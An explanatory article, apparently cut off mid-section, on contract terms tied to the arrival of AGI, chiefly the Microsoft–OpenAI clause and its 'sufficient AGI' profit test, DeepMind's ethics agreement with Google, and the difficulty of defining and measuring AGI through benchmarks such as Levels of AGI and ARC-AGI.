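# AGI clauses: contracts, investments and pledges that depend on the arrival of artificial general intelligence

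## What these commitments are and why companies made them

An AGI clause is a contract term whose effect depends on whether someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual or economic work. The best-known example was part of Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2019 until April 2026. Microsoft held a licence to OpenAI's technology, and the clause would have ended its commercial rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. Those rights were valuable, since Microsoft has collected roughly $9.5 billion in revenue through the relationship, according to court testimony in Quartz (2026).

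The public could not see how Microsoft and OpenAI had defined AGI in their 2019 contract until 2026, when it was released as an exhibit in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company. The contract runs to 36 pages and the definition takes up one line, which The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reproduced: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". It does not specify how to measure this. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, remarks that a deal that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs something more concrete. The companies have since replaced the clause with calendar dates. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 whatever OpenAI builds.

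The term AGI marks a contrast with software that does one thing, such as playing chess or recognising faces. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, explains it as a program that can perform intellectual tasks as well as a human or better. No definition has general agreement. OpenAI used two in 2019, and a machine might well meet the first without meeting the second. Its Microsoft contract defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. OpenAI (2019), announcing the same deal to the public that July, described a system that masters a field to the level of a world expert and masters more fields than any one person could.

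### The five parts of a commitment

In a conditional contract, some duty begins or ends only if a stated event happens. An ordinary example requires an owner to make the final payment when a builder finishes a house. That contract has five parts that are also worth looking for in an AGI commitment.

1. The event. The house is finished, and the drawings and specification describe in detail what "finished" means.
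2. Who decides that it has happened. Often an architect or surveyor signs a certificate, because the builder wants the answer to be yes and the owner may prefer to pay later.
3. What follows. The money falls due and the owner takes possession.
4. How the parties must behave before it. The builder keeps to the drawings. The owner gives access to the site and may not obstruct the work in order to put off paying.
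5. How the terms can change. Both sides sign a written variation.

Builders have finished many houses and courts have heard many disputes about them, so custom can help fill the gaps in a badly drafted building contract. AGI commitments have no such custom behind them, because the event would be the first of its kind and nobody has experience certifying it. The period before it may also last for years, while the technology and the parties' bargaining positions change. Readers tend to focus on the event and skip the fifth part, which is a mistake because Microsoft's clause ended by amendment, without anyone having ruled on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

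### Who has made them, and in what form

OpenAI appears in most of the known cases. It consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a business, which has been called OpenAI Group PBC since October 2025. The Foundation oversees the business and holds about 26% of it. The business is a public benefit corporation, which, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of all its stakeholders.

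Microsoft put about $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023. Amazon competes with Microsoft in cloud computing through Amazon Web Services (AWS). OpenAI already had a deal with AWS before its terms with Microsoft loosened in April 2026 (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). Amazon has also agreed to invest in OpenAI, but is holding back $35 billion until OpenAI meets certain conditions. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. It is relevant here mainly for its safety policy, which commits it to specific precautions once its AI reaches a stated level of ability.

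The commitments themselves come in five main forms.

| Form | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, 2019 to 2026 | The right to use the technology ends |
| Investment | Amazon's $35 billion for OpenAI | An instalment falls due |
| Profit limit | OpenAI's 2019 cap for its first outside investors, at 100 times their stake | Returns above the cap go to the nonprofit |
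| Promise to stop or help | OpenAI's 2018 Charter | OpenAI stops competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and assists it |
| Law or government plan | Duties for developers of AI above a stated level | The duties, or an agency's powers, begin |

Only some of these commitments use the word AGI. A profit cap depends on a sum of money, and a law may depend on computing power. They belong together because each one sets in advance what will happen if AI becomes far more capable or valuable than it was at the time of signing.

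### The lab's problem

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit so that it would not have to earn a return, but the work proved expensive. After the lab's software beat a top professional at the video game Dota 2 in 2017, Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, concluded that "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer". *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes that line from testimony in the Musk trial, along with a 2018 email in which Musk told his co-founders that several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

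A company in that position normally builds a product or sells shares. OpenAI wrote in July 2019 that a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, but that building one would mean changing its focus. Selling ordinary shares was a deeper problem, because a share entitles its holder to a slice of all future profit, without limit, and usually to a vote. When OpenAI introduced its new for-profit arm in March 2019, it said that if it succeeded it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff (OpenAI, 2019). On that forecast, an investor who paid for a few years of computing in return for a tenth of the company, on ordinary terms, would end up owning a tenth of an enormously valuable business.

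Besides needing money, OpenAI thought AGI was dangerous. The March announcement listed machines pursuing goals that their operators had specified wrongly, malicious people subverting deployed systems, and an economy that grows out of control without improving anyone's life. In its 2018 Charter, the statement of principles that its business had to put first, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AGI that would "unduly concentrate power". The same passage said it expected to need "substantial resources". These two statements are in tension, since whoever supplies the resources will normally want some of the power. The founders had already faced this problem when Musk wanted control of the planned for-profit company and the others refused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that they felt no single person should control AGI (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend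 off Elon Musk's accusations*).

OpenAI sold investors a share of its returns from the years before AGI and kept what came after. It capped investors' returns and left the nonprofit's board in charge, allowing only members without a financial stake to vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Investors signed papers that opened with a large purple box warning that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole investment. When Microsoft invested $1 billion, OpenAI offered to license only "pre-AGI technologies", and it did not commit to licensing all of those. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) quotes Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, as saying the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology".

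Ben Recht, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, told Kahn that anyone who had believed in OpenAI's charitable purpose was fooling themselves. The trial did not settle the matter, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified under cross-examination that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, according to the technology news site GeekWire. If that is right, the nonprofit meant to hold AGI on humanity's behalf had a board and legal rights, but possibly no staff of its own to exercise them.

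### Why an investor would agree

Microsoft's terms look poor on paper, because it would pay for the research and lose its rights when the research succeeded, but in 2019 its executives were concerned about competitors. That June its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that competitors' progress in AI had him "very, very worried" (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). Nadella copied in a colleague, Amy Hood, and said the email explained why he wanted to do the deal (Nadella and Scott, 2019, *Thoughts on OpenAI*). Microsoft announced its investment less than six weeks later.

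In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and its preferred partner for selling technology OpenAI developed before AGI. It also received a minority stake and the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board, but had not used that right when Kahn asked. Kahn pointed out at the time that some of the $1 billion was likely to come back to Microsoft as payment for computing services.

Microsoft probably thought it was giving up little by accepting a term that could end its rights, because it doubted the term would ever take effect. Scott told the jury that most people at Microsoft were then "very skeptical" that OpenAI's claims would come true. This explanation is an inference that fits what Microsoft's executives said about the risk, but no document from the trial coverage shows them reasoning in just this way. By January 2023 a memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of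 $92 billion on the $13 billion investment, about seven times the money. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) also reports that target from the planning documents. Nadella confirmed the figures and added that the return could just as easily have been zero.

The term became a bigger problem for Microsoft as the partnership succeeded, because the company was building a large business on a right that might end on an uncertain date. In April 2022, while preparing to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let the young Microsoft supply the software for its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up the larger company. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP [intellectual property] development" and so wanted to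 be sure of access to what the partnership produced.

### An earlier case: DeepMind and Google

Before OpenAI, DeepMind also wanted a parent company's money without its control. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, and Google bought it in January 2014. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) reports that Google confirmed the purchase to the news agency AFP but would say nothing more. Reports of the price range from $400 million to $600 million.

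Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, reported within a day of the sale becoming known that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. The report cited two people familiar with the deal. Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor who was not in the negotiations, said in an article on the Oxford Martin School's website that to the best of his knowledge Google's offer was not the highest, and that DeepMind took it partly because of the board.

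Five years later Hodson described a much stronger commitment. In the year before the sale, he wrote, the two sides had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement drafted by senior London barristers. It placed DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might be created, under the control of an Ethics Board. If the account is accurate, this is the earliest known commitment of the kind, five years older than Microsoft's. Hodson's source for the agreement was one unnamed person familiar with the transaction. A second unnamed source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

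Outsiders know roughly one of the five parts, which is what was supposed to happen when AGI arrived. Neither company has published how the agreement defined AGI, who would declare it, or whether Google could amend the terms.

DeepMind's independence first weakened in the fourth part, conduct in the years before the event. In November 2018 Google took over DeepMind's health division, and its partner hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts or services. DeepMind replied that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent. Even a solid agreement about AGI would not have covered a hospital app.

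DeepMind's managers evidently did not think they had enough protection, because they spent years asking for more. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*, Google ended those talks in 2021. The Verge reported that DeepMind had wanted a structure like a nonprofit's but got oversight by a different ethics board, made up mostly of senior Google executives. The Journal's report did not mention what had become of the first board. These events are hard to reconcile with the claim by Hodson's source that DeepMind had solid legal backing to keep control of its most valuable technology. The agreement may have been weaker than the source believed, or it may have been sound but irrelevant to who ran the company from day to day, since nobody had declared AGI.

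Hassabis stepped aside as chief executive of the unit, now called Google DeepMind, in August 2026 (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Several engineers told Fortune they feared that the old firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). Google disputes this and says that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. Outsiders have little way to judge who is right, because the text of the 2014 agreement has never been made public.

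## Reading a real clause: Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, 2019 to 2024

Outsiders can examine Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI more closely than DeepMind's with Google, because the original contract became public in the Musk trial. Lopatto and Field noted its release in their live coverage for The Verge in May 2026.

The 2019 text shows how the companies first defined AGI. The evidence for the changes they made in 2021 and 2023 is weaker, consisting of testimony, internal emails, and press reports that rely on unnamed people or on documents OpenAI gave its investors.

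### The 2019 contract

The event is the arrival of a single system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, uses nearly the same words but, as Willison quotes it, refers to "highly autonomous systems" in the plural. If OpenAI had one model that outperformed programmers, another that outperformed accountants, and so on through most paid occupations, the models together might meet the Charter's definition even though no single one met the contract's. Nobody has reported whether the drafters intended the difference.

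OpenAI's board had the power to decide whether the company had attained AGI, so one party to the contract judged its own work. Fortune (2024) quotes the company's description of its structure, which says that "the board determines when we've attained AGI". WIRED reported in 2025 that if Microsoft disagreed with the board's finding, its only remedy was to sue. Coverage of the 2019 exhibit does not mention the board, so the parties may have written this power into the original contract or added it later.

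The board was small and did not always know what the company was doing. Two of its members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on social media, according to depositions that GeekWire reviewed. A year later four directors voted to dismiss Altman, and Microsoft learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before he did. Unless the contract required notice, Microsoft could have had similarly little warning of a finding of AGI.

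Accounts differ on what Microsoft would then have lost. OpenAI's statement, as Fortune quotes it, excludes "such a system" from Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. On that wording, Microsoft would lose the AGI system but keep what OpenAI had already licensed to it. GeekWire similarly says Microsoft would lose access to future models. Willison goes further and says Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would become void. If only the AGI system were excluded, Microsoft could keep running its Copilot assistant on the last model before AGI while OpenAI's own customers moved to a much better one. If all the rights were void, it would have to rebuild Copilot or withdraw it.

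The narrow reading has better support because it comes from a party to the contract and fits Nadella's testimony. According to Piedmont Exedra, he testified that Microsoft's initial agreements gave it no interest in OpenAI technology after AGI. Arab News' *Microsoft and OpenAI dueling over artificial general intelligence, The Information reports* (2025) also describes Microsoft as losing access to AGI itself. Microsoft would have remained an investor in any case, and none of these accounts suggests that a finding of AGI would have cancelled its claim on OpenAI's profits.

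Some Microsoft executives objected to the term during the 2019 negotiations because they thought it arbitrary and unenforceable, according to *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (2025). Whether vagueness would have helped Microsoft depends on where the word AGI appears in the contract. If the licence covers everything and a separate term ends it when AGI arrives, a judge who finds that term too vague can strike it out, and the licence continues. OpenAI's public wording instead describes a licence that only ever covered pre-AGI technology. A judge cannot easily remove the vague word from that licence, because without it nobody can tell what Microsoft had licensed.

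Before the event, Microsoft had to supply money and computing, and it had an option to invest a second billion dollars. It also gained a say in how OpenAI was run. An OpenAI memo of June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court filings, refers to "Major Decisions" that included merging, dissolving or reorganising the company and paying money out to partners. These decisions needed the consent of a majority of the limited partners, who are investors that put in money without running the business, with votes weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it had an effective veto. GeekWire's examples do not include a declaration of AGI, so Microsoft apparently could not block the finding that would end its access to new models.

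Either company could refuse to amend the contract, as is normal. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent to reorganise itself, so it could not easily escape the agreement by moving its work into a new kind of company.

Coverage of the 36 pages does not report the terms on notice, disputes or governing law, any of which could change the value of the clause.

- **Notice.** A notice term would fix how long OpenAI had to wait between declaring AGI and withholding a model. A year would let Microsoft prepare its customers, and a day would not.
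- **Disputes.** WIRED's account suggests that a disagreement over AGI would go to court, and not to an arbitrator or technical expert. WIRED was describing the contract as it stood in 2025, however, and the 2019 version may have differed.
- **Governing law.** American courts generally read a duty of good faith into contracts, but states differ on how far that duty limits a party to whom the contract gives a discretion. Microsoft's chances of overturning the board's finding would depend partly on which state's law applied.

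### What changed in 2021 and 2023

In February 2021, while the companies were negotiating a new investment, Altman emailed Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet". The companies closed the deal in March for up to $2 billion and did not disclose it until January 2023. No report on the trial records links this round to a change in the AGI clause. Still, the companies revised the contract mainly when OpenAI needed money, because Microsoft could ask for better terms each time it invested.

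Musk's lawyers cross-examined Nadella to show how much Microsoft had gained over the three deals. According to Piedmont Exedra, Microsoft got OpenAI's "know-how" and an exclusive licence to develop commercial products from its technology, though OpenAI kept the right to sell that technology too. Microsoft could also place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and in future it would be entitled to one for every ten OpenAI employees. The published testimony does not give a year for each of these rights. A declaration of AGI could stop Microsoft from licensing OpenAI's next system, but the embedded staff would still know a good deal about how OpenAI had built the earlier ones.

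The AGI clause changed with the $10 billion investment of January 2023. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises reporting by The Information, the companies added a test called "sufficient AGI". The test is met when OpenAI's board determines that its AI can generate the maximum profits its investors are entitled to. Microsoft's exclusive rights would then end, and OpenAI could sell its products through other cloud companies, as Futurism also reported. According to WIRED, the board had to determine first that OpenAI had reached AGI, and afterwards that it had reached sufficient AGI.

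| | AGI | Sufficient AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the wording | The 2019 contract, now public | Press reports on the 2023 agreement |
| What the system must do | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Be able to generate the profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion |
| Who decides | OpenAI's board | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft's approval |
| How Microsoft can object | By suing | By withholding approval |
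| What OpenAI gains | It can keep the AGI system from Microsoft | It can sell its technology through other cloud companies |

Accounts differ on what Microsoft had to approve. The Decoder reports that Microsoft approved the methodology for making the determination, while *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* reports that it had to approve the determination of sufficient AGI itself. If Microsoft approves only the methodology, OpenAI can apply it and announce the result even if Microsoft dislikes it. If Microsoft must approve the result, it can refuse for as long as the contract allows, and OpenAI would have to show that the refusal broke some other duty. A drafter should state which one the parties mean.

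The "sufficient AGI" condition gave Microsoft some of the protection it had lacked in 2019. OpenAI's board could still declare AGI on its own, but it could not end Microsoft's exclusive position until OpenAI had something valuable enough to pay its investors in full.

The contract, which ran through 2030, also barred Microsoft from developing AGI on its own, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the 2025 article. WIRED also reported this restriction. The published accounts do not give the year the companies agreed to it. The restriction lasted until October 2025, when a new agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with partners, The Decoder reported.

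This restriction made the AGI clause riskier for Microsoft. A customer who may lose a supplier normally prepares a replacement, but the contract limited how good Microsoft's replacement could be. Nadella testified that Microsoft kept building its own knowledge and capabilities during these years, so the restriction evidently did not cover all AI research. The line between permitted and forbidden work presumably depended on the same definition of AGI, which gives no way to recognise a project that is only partway to AGI.

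A conflicting account appears in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, which reports that a source told The Information in December 2024 that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. If so, Microsoft would have lost little from an AGI finding before 2030. But Nadella testified that Microsoft's rights to post-AGI technology dated from the 2025 restructuring, and GeekWire read the court documents as leaving Microsoft exposed to an AGI declaration until that year. The source may have been describing terms the companies were then discussing, but this is a guess.

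### What the $100 billion figure measures

Many readers came to believe that Microsoft and OpenAI had defined AGI as $100 billion in profit. The heise online article *General artificial intelligence* reported that the companies would consider a model AGI "as soon as it generates at least 100 billion dollars in profit". Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* (2024) made the same claim in its headline, but its summary also gave the contract's definition, which concerns economically valuable work.

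The claim wrongly leaves out the capability test, which the 2019 exhibit confirms, and treats the ability to make money as money already made. The Information's report of December 2024, which Willison quotes, refers to systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to the earliest investors. The figure of about $100 billion came from documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. Microsoft was entitled to most of it, $92 billion at the time of the 2023 deal.

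The Information added to the confusion by saying that AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had such systems. Read alone, this wording makes the profit test the whole definition. The Decoder's summary at the time combined the two tests, so that AGI had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also produce about $100 billion for early investors. The reports of June 2025 described the tests as two separate findings with different consequences. That version is the most credible because it explains why the contract needed two terms and several newsrooms reported it.

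The difference between ability and earnings affects how soon the test could be met. The Decoder's 2024 article pointed out that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, and it concluded that the threshold could be many years away. That would follow if OpenAI had to earn the money first. A test of ability relies instead on an estimate of what the technology could earn, so OpenAI could in principle meet it in a year when it made a loss.

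An estimate of this kind depends on its assumptions. A system that could earn $10 billion a year in profit would pass a $100 billion test over twelve years but fail it over five. The result also depends on the price OpenAI could charge, the cost of computing, and whether competitors would soon offer something similar. Approval over the methodology was therefore valuable to Microsoft, even if it had no say over the result, because the length of the forecast alone could decide the outcome.

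The threshold was also rising. A footnote in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board showed the company's return growing by 20% a year from 2025, according to GeekWire's report of Nadella's testimony. Four annual increases would take $92 billion to about $191 billion. By June 2025 Microsoft's figure was already higher than $92 billion, according to The Decoder. If the test followed the investors' entitlement, as its reported wording implies, OpenAI would need a more valuable system every year to pass it, which gave OpenAI a reason to seek the finding early and Microsoft a reason to wait.

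### A model that is AGI but not sufficient AGI

A hypothetical case shows how the two tests would have worked together. Suppose that in late 2024 OpenAI finishes Model X, a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work but is very expensive to run. Using a method Microsoft has approved, OpenAI estimates that Model X could generate $60 billion in total profit, well below the required $100 billion or so.

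OpenAI's board could declare AGI without asking Microsoft, and OpenAI could then keep Model X out of Microsoft's licence. OpenAI could sell Model X to its own customers because it had kept the right to commercialise its technology. It could not offer Model X through Amazon's or Google's cloud, since only a finding of sufficient AGI would allow that. OpenAI would probably have to run Model X on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft would earn fees for hosting it.

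OpenAI's lawyers might object to that last point, because the company's public description excluded an AGI system from its "other commercial terms" with Microsoft as well as from the licences. If cloud exclusivity is a commercial term, it stops covering Model X as soon as the board declares AGI, and OpenAI may sell the model anywhere. Microsoft would reply that this reading leaves the term "sufficient AGI" with almost no effect. Courts usually prefer a reading that gives every term some effect, so Microsoft has the better argument if the press has described the 2023 terms correctly.

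Microsoft could continue to sell products based on OpenAI's earlier models. It could sue to overturn the board's finding, perhaps arguing that Model X cannot do physical work and so falls short of "most" economically valuable work. The judge might have to decide whether Model X was AGI, or only whether the board had reached its view honestly, depending on contract wording that the press has not reported. Microsoft could also decline to invest more, which would soon hurt OpenAI if Model X were expensive to run.

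The bar that ran to 2030 would have stopped Microsoft from building a rival to Model X. It might have lapsed once OpenAI declared AGI, since it would arguably have served its purpose, but no report of the contract mentions such an exception. Without one, Microsoft might have had to rely on older models for more than five years, which would have given it strong reason to bargain. OpenAI would have had strong reason too, because it would own the most capable system in the world but could sell it only through Microsoft's cloud.

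Suppose that OpenAI makes Model X much cheaper to run in 2025 and the estimate rises to $130 billion. Microsoft's entitlement has also grown, to about $110 billion if the 20% increase has taken effect once, and the other early investors' shares come on top of that. OpenAI would probably pass the test. Microsoft's exclusive rights would then end if its approval covered only the method, but if it had to approve the result, it could still refuse.

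The opposite case is a system that makes a great deal of money without being general, such as a model that only designs drugs but could generate $150 billion in profit. Under the sequence that WIRED described, the model would not affect Microsoft's rights, because the board would not have determined that it was AGI. If AGI had meant $100 billion in profit, as the headlines claimed, the model would count as AGI once it had earned that much. An investor who relied on those headlines would have misunderstood which inventions put Microsoft's rights at risk.

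### Why Microsoft accepted the terms

OpenAI insisted on the AGI term in 2019, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. Microsoft had the money OpenAI needed and could presumably have refused. Nadella said in his deposition that Gates wanted Microsoft to develop AI in-house instead, and was clear in "wanting us to just do our own". Nadella and Scott chose to work with OpenAI because they thought its work on large language models, the kind of system that later powered ChatGPT, was more promising than other approaches.

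Microsoft also expected to make its money from a source that depended little on the licence. Hood, its chief financial officer, wrote in July 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Nadella told the jury that the relationship had begun as a loss leader, with Microsoft discounting its services in the hope of a marketing benefit. Losing the right to a hypothetical future system was a small concession for a company that mainly wanted a famous cloud customer.

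By 2023 that reasoning no longer fitted the deal. Nadella testified that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's decision to invest. He called the decision a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams. That choice would be hard to reverse if OpenAI then declared AGI. Nadella gave only commercial reasons, saying that Microsoft answered to its shareholders and negotiated the best deal it could get.

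The profit test probably seemed a long way off when the companies agreed to it. In 2022, when they began negotiating the $10 billion investment, OpenAI's most-cited internal goal was $100 million in revenue, according to notes by Mira Murati, then one of its vice presidents. The investors' maximum profit was about a thousand times that amount. Altman had told staff that they needed to reach the revenue goal to justify Microsoft's next investment.

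The trial record has little direct evidence of what Microsoft's leaders thought about the AGI clause. Scott told the jury that he had some initial concerns about the investment, but according to *Microsoft Exec Backed OpenAI Deal Amid Concerns, Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026), they were about whether the nonprofit's donors had agreed to a for-profit partnership. In a press report, unnamed executives objected that the AGI term was arbitrary and unenforceable, but Microsoft signed anyway. The executives who objected may have lost the argument, or their colleagues may have agreed that the term was unenforceable and seen that as a reason to worry about it less.

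## Defining the event

The difficulty of applying the AGI term supports the Microsoft executives who called it arbitrary. Anyone certifying that a system "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", in the words of the 2019 contract, must first decide which humans to compare it with, what to count when judging "most", whether to include physical work, and how much the system may cost to run.

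### What the one-line definition leaves open

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers who do six kinds of work, an AI system does three of the six better than the typical person in the job.

| Work | Workers | Wage each | Total wages | Is the system better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care and nursing | 30 | $40,000 | $1.2 million | No |
| Building and repair | 20 | $50,000 | $1.0 million | No |
| Driving and delivery | 10 | $40,000 | $0.4 million | No |
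| Clerical work | 15 | $40,000 | $0.6 million | Yes |
| Software | 15 | $120,000 | $1.8 million | Yes |
| Law and finance | 10 | $150,000 | $1.5 million | Yes |

Wages total $6.5 million, and the system is better at work that earns $3.9 million of that, or 60%. A lawyer who weighs work by wages will conclude that this is AGI, but one who counts jobs will disagree, because the system outperforms only 40 of the 100 workers. Both readings are fair. "Economically valuable" suggests weighing by money, but it would be odd to say that a machine outperforms humans at most work when most workers are still better at their jobs. The system also falls short if the lawyer counts kinds of work, because it is better at only three of the six, which is not "most".

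The remaining choices also change the answer. If physical work does not count, the first three rows drop out and the system outperforms people at all the work that remains. If it beats the typical lawyer or analyst but not the best ones, it loses the law and finance row on an expert standard, and its share of wages falls to 37%. Suppose instead that matching one worker's output costs $60,000, which is less than a programmer's wage but more than a clerk's. If the system must also be cheaper than the person, it loses the clerical row and passes with 51%.

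Another problem with weighting jobs by wages is that the system itself may change those wages. If competition from the system halves pay in the three kinds of work it does best, its share of all wages drops from 60% to 43%, and a system that counted as AGI last year no longer does. A drafter can avoid this by fixing the list of jobs and wages at a past date. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) mentions a threshold from forecasting work that uses a fixed list of jobs: AI able to automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not employers have adopted it.

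### Five kinds of trigger

A drafter who wants fewer arguments can choose a different kind of event. Each has its own weakness.

| Trigger | What someone must measure | Cost of checking | How a party could move it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of ability | Performance against people across a wide range of work | High, because it needs tasks, human comparison groups and judges | Choose favourable tasks or an easier comparison group | Whatever the chosen tasks leave out |
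| Test score | The score on one version of one test | Low, often tens of thousands of dollars | Train for the test, change the settings, or decline to take it | Abilities outside the test |
| Economic result | Sales, profits or wages | Low for past results, high for forecasts | Change prices or the timing of sales | Powerful systems that nobody sells |
| Computing power | Arithmetic operations used in training | Low for the developer, high for outsiders | Split the training or stop just short | Better methods, and software added after training |
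| Calendar date | Nothing | None | Only by amending the contract | Whether AI has advanced at all |

The triggers that are easiest to check tend to provide the least evidence of general ability. Researchers have tried to address this by making the descriptions more exact and the tests broader.

### Comparing a system with people

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, proposed a scale to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI. It rates a system's performance and, separately, the range of tasks it can handle, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. The performance levels are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an expert one matches the top 10%, and a virtuoso matches the top 1%. The paper grades autonomy on another scale, so a system could reach a high level while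 a person still directed it.

The DeepMind researchers placed the leading language models of the time at the first level, "Emerging AGI". They thought "Competent AGI", which no public system had reached, was closest to what most people had meant by AGI. As Aguilera Briones points out, the paper describes what a suitable set of tests would require but does not supply one. A contract that named "Competent AGI" as its trigger would still need a list of tasks and a group of skilled adults to perform them. The researchers also warned that a system in use may perform below its true level, because getting the best work out of it is hard. A company that wanted to delay a finding that AGI had arrived could therefore make little effort to draw out its system's full abilities.

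A later proposal, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), comes much closer to a procedure. It sets the standard at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The paper takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results, and gives each a weight of 10%. The tasks are adapted from those that psychologists give people. A system that solves all of them scores 100%, which counts as AGI.

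| Ability | What the tester checks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating text, sounds and images | 2% | 4% |
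| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently without making things up | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | Interpreting, reasoning about and making images | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

A tester measures each ability part by part. General knowledge, for example, has five topics worth 2% each, and one of its common-sense questions is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores for only these two models, so Hendrycks and colleagues offer no figure for the systems that would matter to a contract today.

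The zeros for memory storage show why the level of the trigger matters. A model that retains nothing new can still score 90% if it does everything else perfectly, so a contract that set the trigger at 90% because 100% seemed too strict would let it qualify. The choice of equal weights also matters, because it makes speed count for as much as reasoning, and a party to a contract might care far more about one than the other.

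Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but do not fix the questions, so testers can use the best evaluations available at the time. This keeps the definition current, but two honest testers could use different questions and get different totals. The parties should therefore agree on the questions or on who picks them. Aguilera Briones raises a deeper concern that a test shown to work on people may measure something else in a machine. If a model keeps a file of notes and consults it the next day, one tester may count that as long-term memory and another as an aid that a person taking the test would not have.

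The measure leaves out physical skill and specialised job-specific knowledge, and its creators say it does not directly predict automation. A system could score 85% and take over much of a company's paid work without triggering a clause that requires 100%.

### Test scores and the ARC-AGI series

François Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills it was not prepared for. He thinks performance is the wrong measure because a system can perform well on tasks that resemble its training. His ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that are new to the system and easy for people. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human does.

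The first two versions of ARC-AGI use still visual puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, uses small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to set a human baseline, as it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

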